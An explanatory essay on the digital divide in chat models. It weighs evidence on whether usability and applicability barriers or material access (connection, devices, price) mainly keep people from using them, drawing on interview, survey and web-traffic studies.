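# The digital divide in chat models: access limited by usability and applicability

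## The digital divide and how it applies to chat models

The digital divide is inequality in people's access to a digital technology, their ability to use it, or the benefit they get from it. American officials and researchers adopted the phrase in the 1990s to describe the gap between households with a computer and a modem and those without. Researchers have since applied it to smartphones, broadband and now chat models. A chat model is a large language model (a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce new text) that people deliberately use through conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples.

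The older idea of a digital divide fits chat models awkwardly. In most countries, a person with a phone and an internet connection can use a chat model for free and write to it in ordinary sentences. Yet many people who could use one never do, or try it and get little from it. Researchers disagree about why, and they debate the question in terms drawn from thirty years of research on computers and the internet.

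### From counting households to three levels

The US government first measured household access to telephones, since its policy had long aimed at affordable service for every household. In 1994, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, paid the Census Bureau to add questions about computers and modems to a household survey. NTIA's *Falling Through the Net* (1995) reported the results and called people without the equipment information "have nots". Its follow-up, *Falling Through the Net II* (1998), introduced the phrase "digital divide". By October 1997, 36.6% of American households owned a personal computer and 18.6% had online access. Every income group had gained since 1994, but better-off households had gained more, so the gap in computer ownership between households earning $10,000 to $14,999 and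 those earning $50,000 to $74,999 grew from 38.2 to 47.7 percentage points.

Researchers now use the term "first-level divide" for this kind of gap, in which some people have the technology and others do not. The "have nots" lack material access, meaning the electricity, connection, device and money needed to use the technology.

Jan van Dijk, a communication scientist at the University of Twente, argued early on that lack of equipment was only one of several obstacles to access. Van Dijk and Hacker (2003), in *The Digital Divide as a Complex and Dynamic Phenomenon*, described four, which van Dijk later arranged in *Digital Divide* (2017) as a sequence of motivation, physical access, skills and usage. A person has to want the technology, then obtain it, then learn to operate it and find things with it, before putting it to some purpose. As a technology spreads, the main obstacle moves along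 the sequence. Dutch survey data from 1998 fit this pattern. Household income was the best predictor of who owned the equipment, but it explained little or nothing about who had the skills to use it, for which age and gender mattered more. People can also lose access they once had, when phones break or subscriptions lapse. *Toward a Multifaceted Model of Internet Access for Understanding Digital Divides*, which tested the four steps on a representative Dutch sample, found that motivation and material access remain necessary throughout.

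*Second-Level Digital Divide* (2002), by Eszter Hargittai, then a sociologist at Princeton, is the best-known demonstration of the skills step. She recruited a random sample of 54 internet users from the suburbs of one New Jersey county and watched them look for five things online: local cultural events, music to listen to, tax forms, art by children, and a site comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion. They could use a PC or a Mac and their usual browser, and they had a fast university connection and no time limit. Half of them found all five, in total times ranging from two and a half minutes to just over thirty. Ten found three or fewer, and only 61% found the comparison of candidates. Younger and more experienced users did better, while gender explained little.

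The sample was small, and 40% of it held graduate degrees, so the spread in the whole population was probably wider. The study's main strength is that everyone used good equipment, so equipment could not explain the differences. Gaps in skills and in kinds of use are still known by Hargittai's term, the second-level divide.

Research on outcomes came later. In *The third-level digital divide*, Van Deursen and Helsper (2015) gave that name to differences in what people get out of being online, such as a job or a lower price. They found that people of higher social status gained more from the internet because of what they achieved with it, not because they used it more. The term now covers harms as well as benefits.

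| Level | What differs | On the early web | With a chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Having the technology | A computer and modem at home | A phone, a connection and an account |
| Second | Skills and kinds of use | Being able to find a tax form | Knowing what to ask and when to doubt the answer |
| Third | Benefits and harms that follow | A better job, a cheaper purchase | Less time on paperwork, or a loss through bad advice |

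Mark Warschauer, an education researcher at the University of California, Irvine, thought the phrase "digital divide" did more harm than good because it leads people to believe that equipment will close the gap. His *Dissecting the “Digital Divide”* (2003) draws on three years of fieldwork in Egypt, where the education ministry had put multimedia rooms into most state schools. Local officials kept the rooms locked for fear of damage to the machines, and the logs showed that hardly anyone used them, so the material access in the ministry's accounts barely existed in practice. Warschauer proposed looking at four kinds of resource together: physical equipment, digital content, human skills such as literacy, and the social institutions that support use.

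The Egyptian case is most relevant to chat models for what it shows about content. According to Warschauer's *Technology and Social Inclusion* (2003), about 3% of Egyptians spoke English, yet many Egyptian websites existed only in English, including a popular one for ordering food from restaurants in Cairo and Alexandria. An Arabic speaker who knew no English could not make full use of such a site, even with a computer, a connection and every technical skill. Warschauer gave three reasons why these sites were in English. Arabic computing had no common standard, so site builders had to turn Arabic text into slow-loading images to be sure readers could see it. The internet had arrived first in industries that already worked in English. Its early adopters, whose use supplies the first data about a technology, also typed better in English than in Arabic.

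Warschauer inferred the exclusion from the language figures and did not measure what Arabic speakers would have done with Arabic sites. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, still take the Egyptian case as a precedent for chatbots. The parallel is only partial, because the same chat model can answer in dozens of languages without a separate Arabic edition, though how well it answers depends on how developers made it.

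### How developers make and improve a chat model

To build a chat model, a company first gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and trains the model to predict each next word or piece of a word from what came before. Over trillions of predictions, the model learns grammar, facts and styles of argument. At this stage, who has written text that a company can collect matters more than who uses chat models. A low-resource language, which has little digital text or speech available for training, provides fewer examples to learn from, and Daepp and Slaughter link this kind of scarcity to weaker performance.

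After this stage, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good conversations and on preference data, which are human judgements of which of two answers to the same question is better. They collect many of these judgements and adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind, often with the help of a second model trained to predict the judgements. Some of the judges are paid raters. Others are ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button or choose between two drafts, so their tastes directly influence the model. If the judges prefer long and thorough answers, the model will give such answers to everyone. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, developers can also reward the model for correct answers without asking for anyone's preference, though somebody still has to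 decide which problems to include.

Developers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. Users influence benchmarks indirectly, depending on whether the makers took their tasks from real conversations, school examinations or their own idea of what is difficult. Developers tend to work on what they can score, so if no benchmark contains a task, models may do it badly for years without anyone at the company noticing.

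After a chat model is released, its conversations with users are stored in interaction logs. Developers study these logs to learn what people ask for and where the model fails, and they may train later versions on them where their terms allow it. People who never use a chat model leave no logs and give no thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. For this reason, Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025), in *Attention to Non-Adopters*, object to developers' reliance on data from existing users. A model may still serve non-users well, because an ability it gains from one group's requests can carry over to another's.

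### Usability barriers, applicability barriers and a test

A usability barrier is something in the system's interface, language or behaviour that stops a person with material access from using it well. An applicability barrier is a mismatch between what the system does well and what the person needs done.

The same problem can often be described as a usability barrier in the system or a skills gap in its users. Van Dijk and Hacker already attributed the lack of digital skills partly to "insufficient user-friendliness", along with poor education and a shortage of people to help. The label matters because it affects whether the remedy is to train users or redesign the system. Daepp and Slaughter warn against describing language barriers as a skills gap, which would leave users to learn English or another well-served language. Applicability barriers resemble the lack of "usage opportunities"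 in van Dijk and Hacker's older sequence, by which they chiefly meant that a person's job, schooling and social circle offered few occasions to use a computer to advantage. With an applicability barrier, the person has an occasion to use the system, but the system doesn't help.

One way to separate usability and applicability barriers from cost is to give a person a decent device, a reliable connection and a free account. If they then use the chat model well, the obstacle was equipment or money. If they try and fail, a practised user sits with them and tries the same system. The barrier was usability if the helper gets something useful out of it, and applicability if the helper cannot. People who decline to try belong to neither group, and they may have good reasons. Hargittai's experiment came close to this test for the web, although she supplied no helper and observed only people who already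 used the internet.

Teresa, a hypothetical 57-year-old hospital cleaner, speaks Portuguese at home. A library scheme lends her a phone with a data plan and sets up a free account. She wants to know the deadline for replying to a letter from her landlord's agent about a rent increase. She types in the English text with one finger and gets back nine paragraphs under headings. The date is in the sixth, and she gives up after ten minutes. Her niece then photographs the letter, asks aloud in Portuguese for only the deadline, and gets it in a few seconds. The phone was adequate and the system could answer the question, so Teresa's barrier was usability.

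Teresa learns to do it her niece's way. The following week she needs somebody to sit with her father on Thursdays, for the two hours between the end of his carer's visit and the end of her own shift. The chat model produces a sensible list of care agencies and a polite message to a neighbour, but Teresa has already asked the neighbour and tried the agencies, which have waiting lists. Her niece gets no further with the model. This is an applicability barrier, because the answers are short, clear and in the right language but don't help Teresa find anyone to sit with her father. If a paid version could ring every agency in the county until it found an available carer, the obstacle would be price again, and one would have to repeat the test with a paid account.

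Real cases are messier, mainly because of time. The slowest of Hargittai's fully successful users took almost 28 minutes longer than the fastest to reach the same five results. A retired person with a free afternoon can spare that time, but someone between two shifts cannot, so a clumsy system limits that person's access even when the account is free. Survey answers are also ambiguous. In American figures from 2000 that van Dijk and Hacker cite, 17% of households that owned a computer or a WebTV but never went online with it gave "too expensive" as the reason, and 9% gave "no time". "No time" could reflect a poor household's long working hours, a machine that was awkward to use, or a lack of interest.

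Free accounts raise a similar difficulty. Van Dijk and Hacker observed that "free" internet access came with monthly fees, long contracts, loss of privacy or poor service. A free chat account may have a cap on use or a weaker model, and a user who runs into either may blame the system's design when the cause is the price. On an old phone with a small screen, the device and the design both make a wordy answer hard to read. A person who has heard that chat models are difficult, or good only for office work, may never try one. Van Dijk lists expected usefulness and expected ease of use among the things that make people want a technology.

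There are four main views of what keeps people from using chat models. Zhou and colleagues argue that usability and applicability now limit access more than any physical constraint does. Others respond that access still depends mainly on connection, devices and price, since people must get online before a bad interface can hinder them. A more hopeful view is that the gaps will close as use spreads, because early adopters pay for a technology that later becomes cheaper and easier for everyone else. The last view is that many non-users have chosen not to use chat models. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) call this a "willingness divide" in countries where most people are already online.

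## The view that chat models shut people out by how they work and what they are for

*Attention to Non-Adopters* makes the fullest case that chat models themselves keep people out. It first circulated in October 2025, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published it in July 2026. Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, work in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Theirs is a position paper, so they argue for a view and use their data to illustrate it. They count someone who never opens a chat model as a non-adopter, even if she reads the AI summary above her search results every morning.

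### From adopters' data to exclusion

Zhou and colleagues grant that chat models are getting more expensive, but hold that access is "primarily not a physical constraint". They trace the problem to the data developers learn from. Interaction logs, preference data and user studies come mainly from adopters, who tend to be educated, urban and male. Tasks that matter to other people seldom appear in this data, so developers neither train nor test models on those tasks. Other people then find that chat models suit them poorly and stay away, so the next round of data is just as narrow. They call the focus on early adopters "not neutral" because it builds the preferences of a "tech-savvy demographic" into the models.

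They compare this with car safety. Engineers tested seatbelts mainly on male bodies, and women still suffer higher rates of injury and death in crashes. The engineers could have caused this without meaning any harm, just by treating the bodies they tested as standard.

Crash researchers could count injuries among women and men who had used the same equipment, but the argument about chat models lacks comparable evidence. A similar study would give adopters and non-adopters the same model and the same tasks, then compare how well they did. Zhou and colleagues ran no such study, and they say they "speculate" about what designing for adopters does to everybody else.

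People who hold this view separate voluntary from involuntary non-use of chat models, following earlier research on people who stayed off the internet. They accept that many people have legitimate reasons to refuse or stop, and they want non-use to be a choice. Their argument therefore depends on there being many people who would use a chat model if it were easier to use or more relevant to them.

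### What 23 interviewees found difficult

To find such people, the team interviewed 23 Americans by video in the spring of 2024. Fourteen had never used a chat model, and eight of the other nine had used one no more than ten times. In a pilot with 15 other people, non-adopters had struggled to imagine any use for a chat model, and the researchers worried that showing typical uses would suggest these were the correct ones. So they first asked about tedious and difficult parts of daily life, and only then played recordings of ChatGPT being used for everyday tasks, such as writing to a school about a child's absence.

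Several interviewees wanted to learn but had nobody to teach them. One said she was bad with technology and "no one wanted to help me". Another had heard of ChatGPT from her younger sister, who promised to show her how it worked but never did. Nine of the 23 described the effort of constantly learning new technology, and seven had trouble with the software they already used.

The paper also names three features of chat models that could get in the way: long answers, which are hard for people who speak English as a second language, and the need to type and to read from a screen, which some people struggle with. It suggests more use of speech, and training models to give shorter answers. Spoken replies already exist, but in a British survey from December 2025, reported in *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), 87% of people who used chat models at least weekly mainly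 chose text replies and 1% mainly chose voice. Text already works for these people, so we can infer little from the survey about what non-adopters would choose.

Some of the most striking stories are about tasks that people gave up. One woman left a nursing degree after five years because she was not comfortable with computers. Another interviewee had spent almost two years looking for a dentist and blamed online booking, saying "their websites are horrible and don't work". The nursing student faced an ordinary skills barrier, like those Hargittai observed among web users, and the dentists' websites were at fault in the other case, so a chat model caused neither problem. A chat model that could use the booking page might have found the dentist, but it might equally have been another program that the nursing student was uncomfortable using.

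Over half of the interviewees mentioned domestic work, much of it planning rather than physical effort. A school employee called scheduling "a huge nightmare" and wished a chat model could take in every timetable and find a slot for pupils from two grades. Others wanted information that fitted their circumstances, such as advice from someone who understood their pension, or guidance on diseases common among African Americans. By contrast, 16 of the 23 said they had no trouble with calculations or creative tasks.

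*The digital divide in chat models* uses these interviews to "build intuition" and does not estimate how common each problem is, which the sample would not support. The team started with people in its own communities and asked them to suggest others (snowball sampling). Seven of the 23 interviewees worked in health care, and 19 were women, partly because many of the men the team approached had used chat models too often to qualify. A group with more men might have talked less about running a household. The team adds that an hour-long video call is too short to build trust, so people may have kept their more sensitive needs to themselves. It also collected no information on disability, although several interviewees raised physical needs.

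### Who the non-adopters were, and what they put first

In the spring of 2025 the team surveyed 230 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to answer questions. The 136 non-adopters used a chat model every few months at most. The 94 adopters used one daily according to the paper's appendix, or at least a few times a week according to its main text. People who used one a few times a month fell into neither group, which makes the contrast sharper than it would be across the whole population.

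Respondents without a two-year degree were a little more than a third as likely to be adopters as those with professional degrees or doctorates. Rural respondents were 40% less likely to be adopters than urban ones, and women were 30% less likely than men. Race, age and income made less difference.

The size of these gaps depends on how the team built the sample. Adopters are so common on Prolific that the researchers turned some away at random to balance the numbers of adopters and non-adopters. Suppose that 90 of 100 urban members and 80 of 100 rural members use chat models regularly. Rural members are then 11% less likely to be adopters. If the researchers keep only one adopter in nine, the urban sample has 10 adopters and 10 non-adopters, and the rural sample has about 9 adopters and 20 non-adopters. Adopters now make up 50% of the urban sample and about 31% of the rural sample, so rural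 members look almost 40% less likely to be adopters. This kind of balancing can greatly enlarge a gap but doesn't change its direction.

Surveys with better samples confirm that use is higher among men and people with more education. For *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT*, Pew Research Center surveyed a panel it recruits by drawing home addresses at random. In early 2025, 18% of Americans with no education beyond high school had used ChatGPT, compared with 52% of those with a postgraduate degree. In *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random-sample panel of 12,224 Americans twice, a year apart, and found more use among men and college graduates.

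They also found more use among younger and better-paid people, whereas Zhou and colleagues' survey found only small differences by age. Pew found use among 58% of adults under 30 and 10% of those aged 65 and over. Zhou and colleagues had only 18 respondents aged 65 or over, all comfortable enough online to take paid surveys, so they probably missed most of the age gap.

The survey also asked people to pick the three most important kinds of task in their lives from a list of ten, adapted from an international study of adult skills. Non-adopters were more than four times as likely as adopters to pick physical tasks, such as cleaning, cooking and yard work, and 60% more likely to pick caring for others. Adopters more often chose creative tasks, reading and writing, and technology navigation, such as uploading tax documents. Turning away adopters at random does not distort these figures, because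 they compare shares within each group.

The evidence for a difference is much stronger for physical tasks than for caregiving. Zhou and colleagues used a two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap between two shares by the typical gap that chance would produce. Researchers usually treat a score beyond about 2 as evidence of a real difference. Comparing two groups on ten tasks makes a false positive more likely, however, and a common correction raises the threshold to about 2.8. Physical tasks scored 6.13, well above that threshold, and caregiving scored 2.35, below it.

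The comparison also doesn't adjust for demographic differences between the two groups. If women do more caregiving and are less likely to be adopters, some of the caregiving gap may come from gender. The main point would still hold, since developers who learn only from adopters would still hear less about caregiving. But it would be harder to tell whether the choice of tasks explains why people don't use chat models.

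The survey and interview results differ on technology. Several interviewees described online forms and appointments as a serious obstacle, but in the survey, adopters ranked such tasks among their most important more often than non-adopters did. Because a task can be painful without being important, the team also asked which three tasks were most painful. The two groups gave similar answers for many of the ten tasks, though one clear difference was that adopters found learning new skills more painful. The survey therefore provides little evidence that non-adopters as a group struggle more with technology, but the people who struggle most are also the least likely to be on Prolific.

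### The crowdworkers who rate answers

Researchers often recruit paid raters for preference data through sites like Prolific. In September 2025, Zhou and colleagues asked 500 American Prolific members about their own use of chat models, without screening anyone out. Fewer than 5% had never used one. They compared this with Pew's finding that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT, and concluded that the people who label data have overwhelmingly adopted chat models.

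The gap between the two figures looks wider than it was, for two reasons. Pew asked only about ChatGPT, while the crowdworkers could name any chat model, including Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Pew also did its survey in February and March 2025, about half a year before the check on Prolific, when use was rising quickly.

Even so, most of the gap remains when the questions match. When Pew asked in February 2026 about chatbots in general, 51% of Americans said they never used one, roughly ten times the share among the crowdworkers. The pattern is the same in Britain. Enock and Margetts also recruited through Prolific, with a sample matched to the population by age, gender and region, and 93% of their 2,002 respondents had used a chat model. In two other British surveys they cite, the figure was 40% in 2025 and 58% in 2026. Such matching does not make a sample representative in other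 respects, and 89% of their respondents rated their own digital skills as good or very good.

Other ways of recruiting online have the same effect. *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025), from the German social science institute GESIS, compared people who had joined a panel through Facebook and Instagram ads with people from a random sample. At the end of 2023, regular use of ChatGPT was twice as common among those recruited through the ads.

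Zhou and colleagues are therefore right that paid online raters are mostly adopters. It is less certain how much this affects the chat models most people use, because the check covers one website, and the companies behind those models also employ their own raters and collect judgements from users. Zhou and colleagues also did not compare the answers that adopters and non-adopters prefer. If both groups prefer the same answers, it makes little difference who rates them.

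The finding also weakens the team's survey. If fewer than one in twenty Prolific members have never used a chat model, those few are unusual, because they are comfortable with online forms and earn money from them but haven't tried ChatGPT. Only 38 of the survey's 136 non-adopters had never used a chat model. The other 98 used one every few months, so their answers are better evidence about occasional users than about people who have never started.

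### Whether different needs mean a worse service

Zhou and colleagues give fairly good evidence that non-adopters prioritize different tasks from adopters. Their conclusion also requires that chat models could help with those tasks but currently do so poorly.

Both steps are doubtful for the physical tasks, where the survey difference was largest. A person may rank cleaning and yard work among the most important things she does without wanting to discuss them with anyone. A chat model can suggest a recipe or draw up a cleaning rota, but it cannot cook or clean. Zhou and colleagues reply that much of this work is mental. Someone has to remember the appointments, keep the peace and make sure everyone knows the plans, and a language model could plausibly do some of this. Their reply is fair for the school timetable but weaker for Teresa, the hypothetical cleaner, who needed somebody to sit with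 her father on Thursdays, not help with planning.

The team did ask respondents how likely they would be to use an AI tool that was good at each of the ten tasks. That question is much more relevant than the ranking by importance on which they base their argument.

The evidence on whether models do these tasks badly is indirect. Zhou and colleagues searched the publications of the Association for Computational Linguistics for work that might meet the needs they had heard about. They found little on physical or domestic tasks. Research on scheduling with language models dealt with computer systems, not people's calendars, and tests of question answering relied on facts with a single right answer. One team had used chat models to help doctors get an insurer's approval for a treatment, and Zhou and colleagues suggest extending that work to help patients understand what their policies cover.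 They call the general pattern "me-search", meaning that researchers work on the problems of people like themselves.

A general chat model can explain an insurance policy to a patient even if no researcher has written a paper on that task, so a gap in the research literature does not prove a gap in what models can do. The team's own demonstrations, which the interview script introduces as tasks that language models complete "aptly", also suggest this. They include finding a time when several people can meet, summarising visa requirements, and adapting a grocery list for a vegan family. If ChatGPT could already do these things in the spring of 2024, the interviewees' problem with such tasks was that they did not know about it or could not operate it. That is at most a usability barrier, and better training data would do little to remove it.

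Zhou and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that models built on adopters' data may be good at other things, but argue that an ability nobody designed or tested will not be reliable. This is reasonable where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. A patient who gets a fluent but wrong account of her insurance policy may not find out until the bill arrives, and if no developer tests that task, the error can persist from one version of the model to the next. Zhou and colleagues call for measuring how often this happens but do not attempt it.

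Surveys that ask people why they do not use AI offer another check. In Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), 64% of Europeans who had not recently used generative AI said the main reason was that they felt no need, and 14% said it was that they were not sure how. The order was similar in an American poll that allowed several answers, Verasight's *“I don't need it” is the top reason Americans skip AI* (2025), where 54% said they did not need it and 24% that they did not know how to use it. Know-how played a larger role in Pew's survey. *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% of non-users called not knowing how a major reason and another 26% a minor one.

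Usability is thus an obstacle for somewhere between a seventh and a half of non-users, depending on how one asks. "No need" is harder to interpret. It could reflect an applicability barrier, but it could also come from someone who is getting on well without a chat model or doesn't know what one can do. People give this answer not only when a checklist offers it. When Kaye (2026), in *Taking no seriously*, asked about 100 Americans to say in their own words why they had not used a chatbot in the past week, having no use for one was by far the most common reply. But the pilot interviews at Stanford suggest that this reply may not mean what it appears to, since people who had trouble imagining any use for a chat model would naturally say that they did not need one.

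The Pew data also suggest that it is optimistic to see many non-adopters as would-be users. Only 5% of non-users thought it very or extremely likely that they would start within a year, 16% thought it somewhat likely, and 67% thought it unlikely. The interviewees who said they would love to learn were talking to researchers who study chat models, and some may have been polite. Still, half of the country's adults are non-users, so the fifth of them who thought they were at least somewhat likely to start make up roughly one adult in ten, and serving them badly would affect many people.

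None of this evidence can settle the claim that the barriers to access are not mainly physical. Everyone the team interviewed could join a video call, and everyone it surveyed had a device and a connection. The team acknowledges that its methods assume this, along with fluent English and an address in the United States. Within that country, polls give the claim some support. Just 5% of the non-users in Verasight's survey said that AI was too expensive, and Ipsos' *Lack of need and lack of trust are still barriers* reports single-digit figures for both affordability and access. But most Americans have long been online, so their answers cannot show what keeps people out in countries where many still have no connection.

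## The view that connection, devices and price still decide

Zhou and colleagues drew their evidence from Americans who were already online, while the case for material access starts with people who are offline. Someone without electricity, a phone or money for data can't use a chat model, however short or clear its answers are. In rich countries, the argument is about the quality of access. Almost anyone there can open a free account, but people with a good computer and a paid plan may get much more out of a chat model.

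### How many people lack the basics

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates in *Facts and Figures 2026* that 2 billion people, about a quarter of the world's population, do not use the internet. The share of people who use it is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries. The World Bank (2026) counts 655 million people without electricity, more than 560 million of them in Sub-Saharan Africa. SEforALL, an international organisation that works on energy access, reports in *Universal Electricity Access by 2030* that 89 million people gained electricity in 2024, but the total without it fell by only 11.5 million, presumably because the population without power was also growing. SEforALL expects 644 million people to still lack electricity in 2030.

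Lack of a signal explains little of this. ITU estimates that 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, which leaves roughly 250 million who do not. Even if all of them are offline, they make up only an eighth of the 2 billion people offline. The rest live where a phone could connect, but many don't have one. In low-income countries, only 57% of people aged ten and over own a phone, compared with more than 95% in high-income countries. Others have a phone but little money for data.

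How expensive mobile data looks depends on what its price is compared with. ITU puts the median price of a basic mobile data package in the least developed countries at 6.1% of national income per head, well above the usual affordability target of 2%. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank analysis (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026), compares the price with household budgets. It finds that in low-income countries, five gigabytes of mobile data cost more than 15% of the average person's total budget. Food takes about 60%, so the package would use more than a third of what remains. The household measure is probably closer to what a family faces, because national income includes company profits and taxes that the family cannot spend.

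However, a typed conversation uses very little of that package. A 500-word answer in English is about 3,000 characters, or three kilobytes. Even if the app sent a hundred times as much data alongside each answer, five gigabytes would cover more than 16,000 answers. The price of data is therefore a bigger barrier to the internet as a whole than to chat models. Someone who already pays to send messages can usually afford to type a few questions as well.

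The largest count comes from the *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) by Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, which estimates that nearly four billion people, half the world, lack the basics needed to use AI. These basics include digital skills as well as electricity and the internet. Since ITU counts only 2 billion people offline, about half of the four billion are presumably online already but lack the skills. That half is at least as good evidence that chat models are too hard to use as that people cannot reach them.

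The skills figures are hard to apply to chat models. Mahler and colleagues report that less than 5% of people in low-income countries had basic digital skills in 2023, meaning that they used such things as email, web search and online shopping. But a person who has never bought anything online may still be able to ask a chat model a question aloud. Few countries measure digital skills well. Only eight reported an overall skill level for ITU's *Internet users' digital skills uneven* (2025), and among them the share of internet users with at least basic skills ranged from 16% to 74%.

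### The gap among people who are already online

Liu and Wang (2025), two World Bank economists, used web traffic estimates from Semrush to study visits to the 40 most popular generative AI sites. Their paper, *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (published in *World Development* in 2026), found that low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of the visits in March 2024, and middle-income countries for about half.

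Low-income countries' share of visits to chatbots was small, but it was nearly three times their share of visits to Google. This considerably strengthens the material view, because if chat models were unusually hard to use or irrelevant in poor countries, one would expect the chatbot share to be the lower of the two. The comparison suggests that people in those countries use most of the web lightly, and that their low use of chat models is part of a wider lack of access.

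Being offline still doesn't explain most of the gap. In a follow-up with the same title, Liu, Huang and Wang (2025) estimated that 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. Combining these estimates with ITU figures on the share of people online gives about 22% of the whole population in high-income countries and 0.2% in low-income ones, a hundredfold gap. The difference in how many people are online accounts for a factor of about three, and the difference in use among internet users accounts for the remaining factor of 34.

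These proportions are rough because the two sets of figures come from different years and web traffic figures exclude the use of AI built into other apps. ChatGPT is also only one chat model, though Liu and colleagues found a 24-fold gap in visits per internet user when they counted 60 tools together.

Defenders of the material view can reply that "internet user" covers very different kinds of access. The term includes both someone with fibre at home and someone who buys a small data bundle that runs out in two days. According to ITU, 5G networks reach 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones, and the average mobile broadband subscription carries 20 gigabytes a month in high-income countries and 3.4 in low-income ones.

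*The first-level digital divide shifts from inequalities in physical access ...* (2019), by Alexander van Deursen and Jan van Dijk, makes this argument about the Netherlands, a rich country where nearly everyone was online. Their representative survey found that people still differed in the range and quality of their devices, in extras such as printers and second screens, and in their ability to keep paying for repairs, software and subscriptions. These differences correlated with differences in skills, in what people did online and in what they gained from it. Van Deursen and van Dijk concluded that the first-level divide persists even when nearly everyone is connected, because people have to maintain their connections and some can afford much better equipment than others.

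The point about devices fits the early use of ChatGPT. Liu and Wang found that less than half of its traffic came from mobile devices in March 2024, compared with more than 80% for Google and YouTube. Its traffic also fell by about 40% at weekends. People were mostly using it at a desk, for work or study. Someone with only a phone could open the same site but would have found it harder to work through a long document. The figures do not prove that lacking a computer kept people from using ChatGPT, since people with desk jobs have both a computer and more reason to use a chat model.

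Liu and Wang also compared ChatGPT visits per internet user across countries to see which national features went with heavier use. They tested one feature at a time, adjusting for income per head and the quarter of the year. The strongest links were with two material features, internet speed and the share of people using 4G, and two non-material ones, literacy and English proficiency. Because they tested each feature separately, and countries with fast internet also tend to have more literate populations, the results cannot show which feature matters most. Liu and Wang also say that the links are not causal. Microsoft likewise cites internet access, electricity and digital skills together to explain why 27.5% of working-age people in developed countries used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4% in developing ones (The Star, *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens,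 Microsoft says*, 2026).

The Philippines is the hardest case to explain by income. It is a lower-middle-income country, yet in March 2024 it had 1.18 ChatGPT visits per internet user, above the median of 0.91 for high-income countries. Liu and Wang attribute this to its large outsourcing industry, in which many people answer customers or process documents for foreign companies. Once Filipinos had a workable connection, having a use for ChatGPT seems to have mattered more than income.

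### What a paid account adds

Paid plans, commonly about $20 a month in the United States, have higher limits than free accounts and add stronger models or extra features. These features now include OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, which can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. OpenAI launched Dots on more expensive plans in September 2026 and, on 2 December, opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

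An agent that wrote to every care agency each week might be worth $20 to Teresa, the hypothetical cleaner. But it could not shorten the waiting lists, so she might pay and still have nobody to sit with her father.

Few American households currently pay for generative AI. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) cites customer data from two banks. About 2% of households at PNC Bank paid for a subscription, up roughly 155% in a year, according to card data reported by CBS News. Bank of America's research institute put the share at about 3% in March 2026. Each figure covers only that bank's customers and leaves out accounts that employers buy.

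Price is unlikely to be the main reason so few households pay for AI. In the same PNC data, about 25% of households paid for streaming and 5% spent money on sports betting. Many households without an AI subscription could therefore find $20 for something they wanted. The average AI subscription lasted seven months, which suggests that a fair number of people try one and then decide against it. Free accounts also seem to be enough for most purposes. Pew found that 24% of American adults used a chatbot every day in early 2026, so most daily users must be managing without paying for one themselves. Illingworth likewise suggests that people may not pay because the free version is good enough.

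The bank figures are therefore weak evidence of who is shut out of chat models, but better evidence of who may miss out as companies put their most useful features behind a subscription. The American price of $240 a year would exclude almost everyone in poor countries. The World Bank classes a country as low-income when its annual national income per head is below roughly $1,200.

### Why richer Americans use AI more

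In the United States, AI use rises steeply with income even though a basic version is free. According to US Census Bureau figures reported in *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026), 77% of adults in households earning $150,000 or more had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 42% in households earning under $25,000.

The income gap may not be an effect of money itself. About two in five adults in the poorest group had used AI, so a low income does not rule it out, and few non-users in the Verasight and Ipsos polls blamed the cost. Income is also correlated with education, occupation, age and free time. The Census gap by education is even wider than the gap by income: 75% of people with a bachelor's degree had used AI, compared with 33% of those who had not finished high school.

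An invented example shows how much of an income gap education alone could produce. Suppose that 80% of graduates and 40% of everyone else use AI, whatever they earn. If graduates make up 75% of adults in the richest households and 15% in the poorest, then 70% of the richest group and 46% of the poorest will use AI. The gap is 24 percentage points even though income itself has no effect, compared with the 35 points the Census found.

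The kind of work people do probably explains some of the rest. Bailey also cites a poll of American and British workers by the Financial Times and the research company Focaldata, which found that more than 60% of high earners used AI every day, compared with 16% of lower earners. A manager who writes reports has more reason to use a chat model than a warehouse picker does, and her employer may pay for her account.

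Money may still matter. A low income can mean an old phone, a shared computer or a second job that leaves no time to learn something new, and a free account does not remove these obstacles. To find out how much they matter, researchers would need to compare people with the same education and the same kind of work but different incomes. The separate Census percentages for income and education do not allow that comparison.

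### How cost and usability make each other worse

Writers on AI risk described exclusion in terms of cost early on. In 2023, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues listed the benefits and risks of language models that adapt to each user in *Personalisation within bounds*. Their summary table describes one risk, "access disparities", as excluding people who "cannot afford or access the technology". Their fuller discussion also mentions people who cannot manage the interface. They also worry that if a model does a worse job than a doctor or lawyer but costs much less, poorer people may have to rely on it while richer people keep the human expert. Heavy use among the poor would then be a sign of disadvantage, which counts of users would not show.

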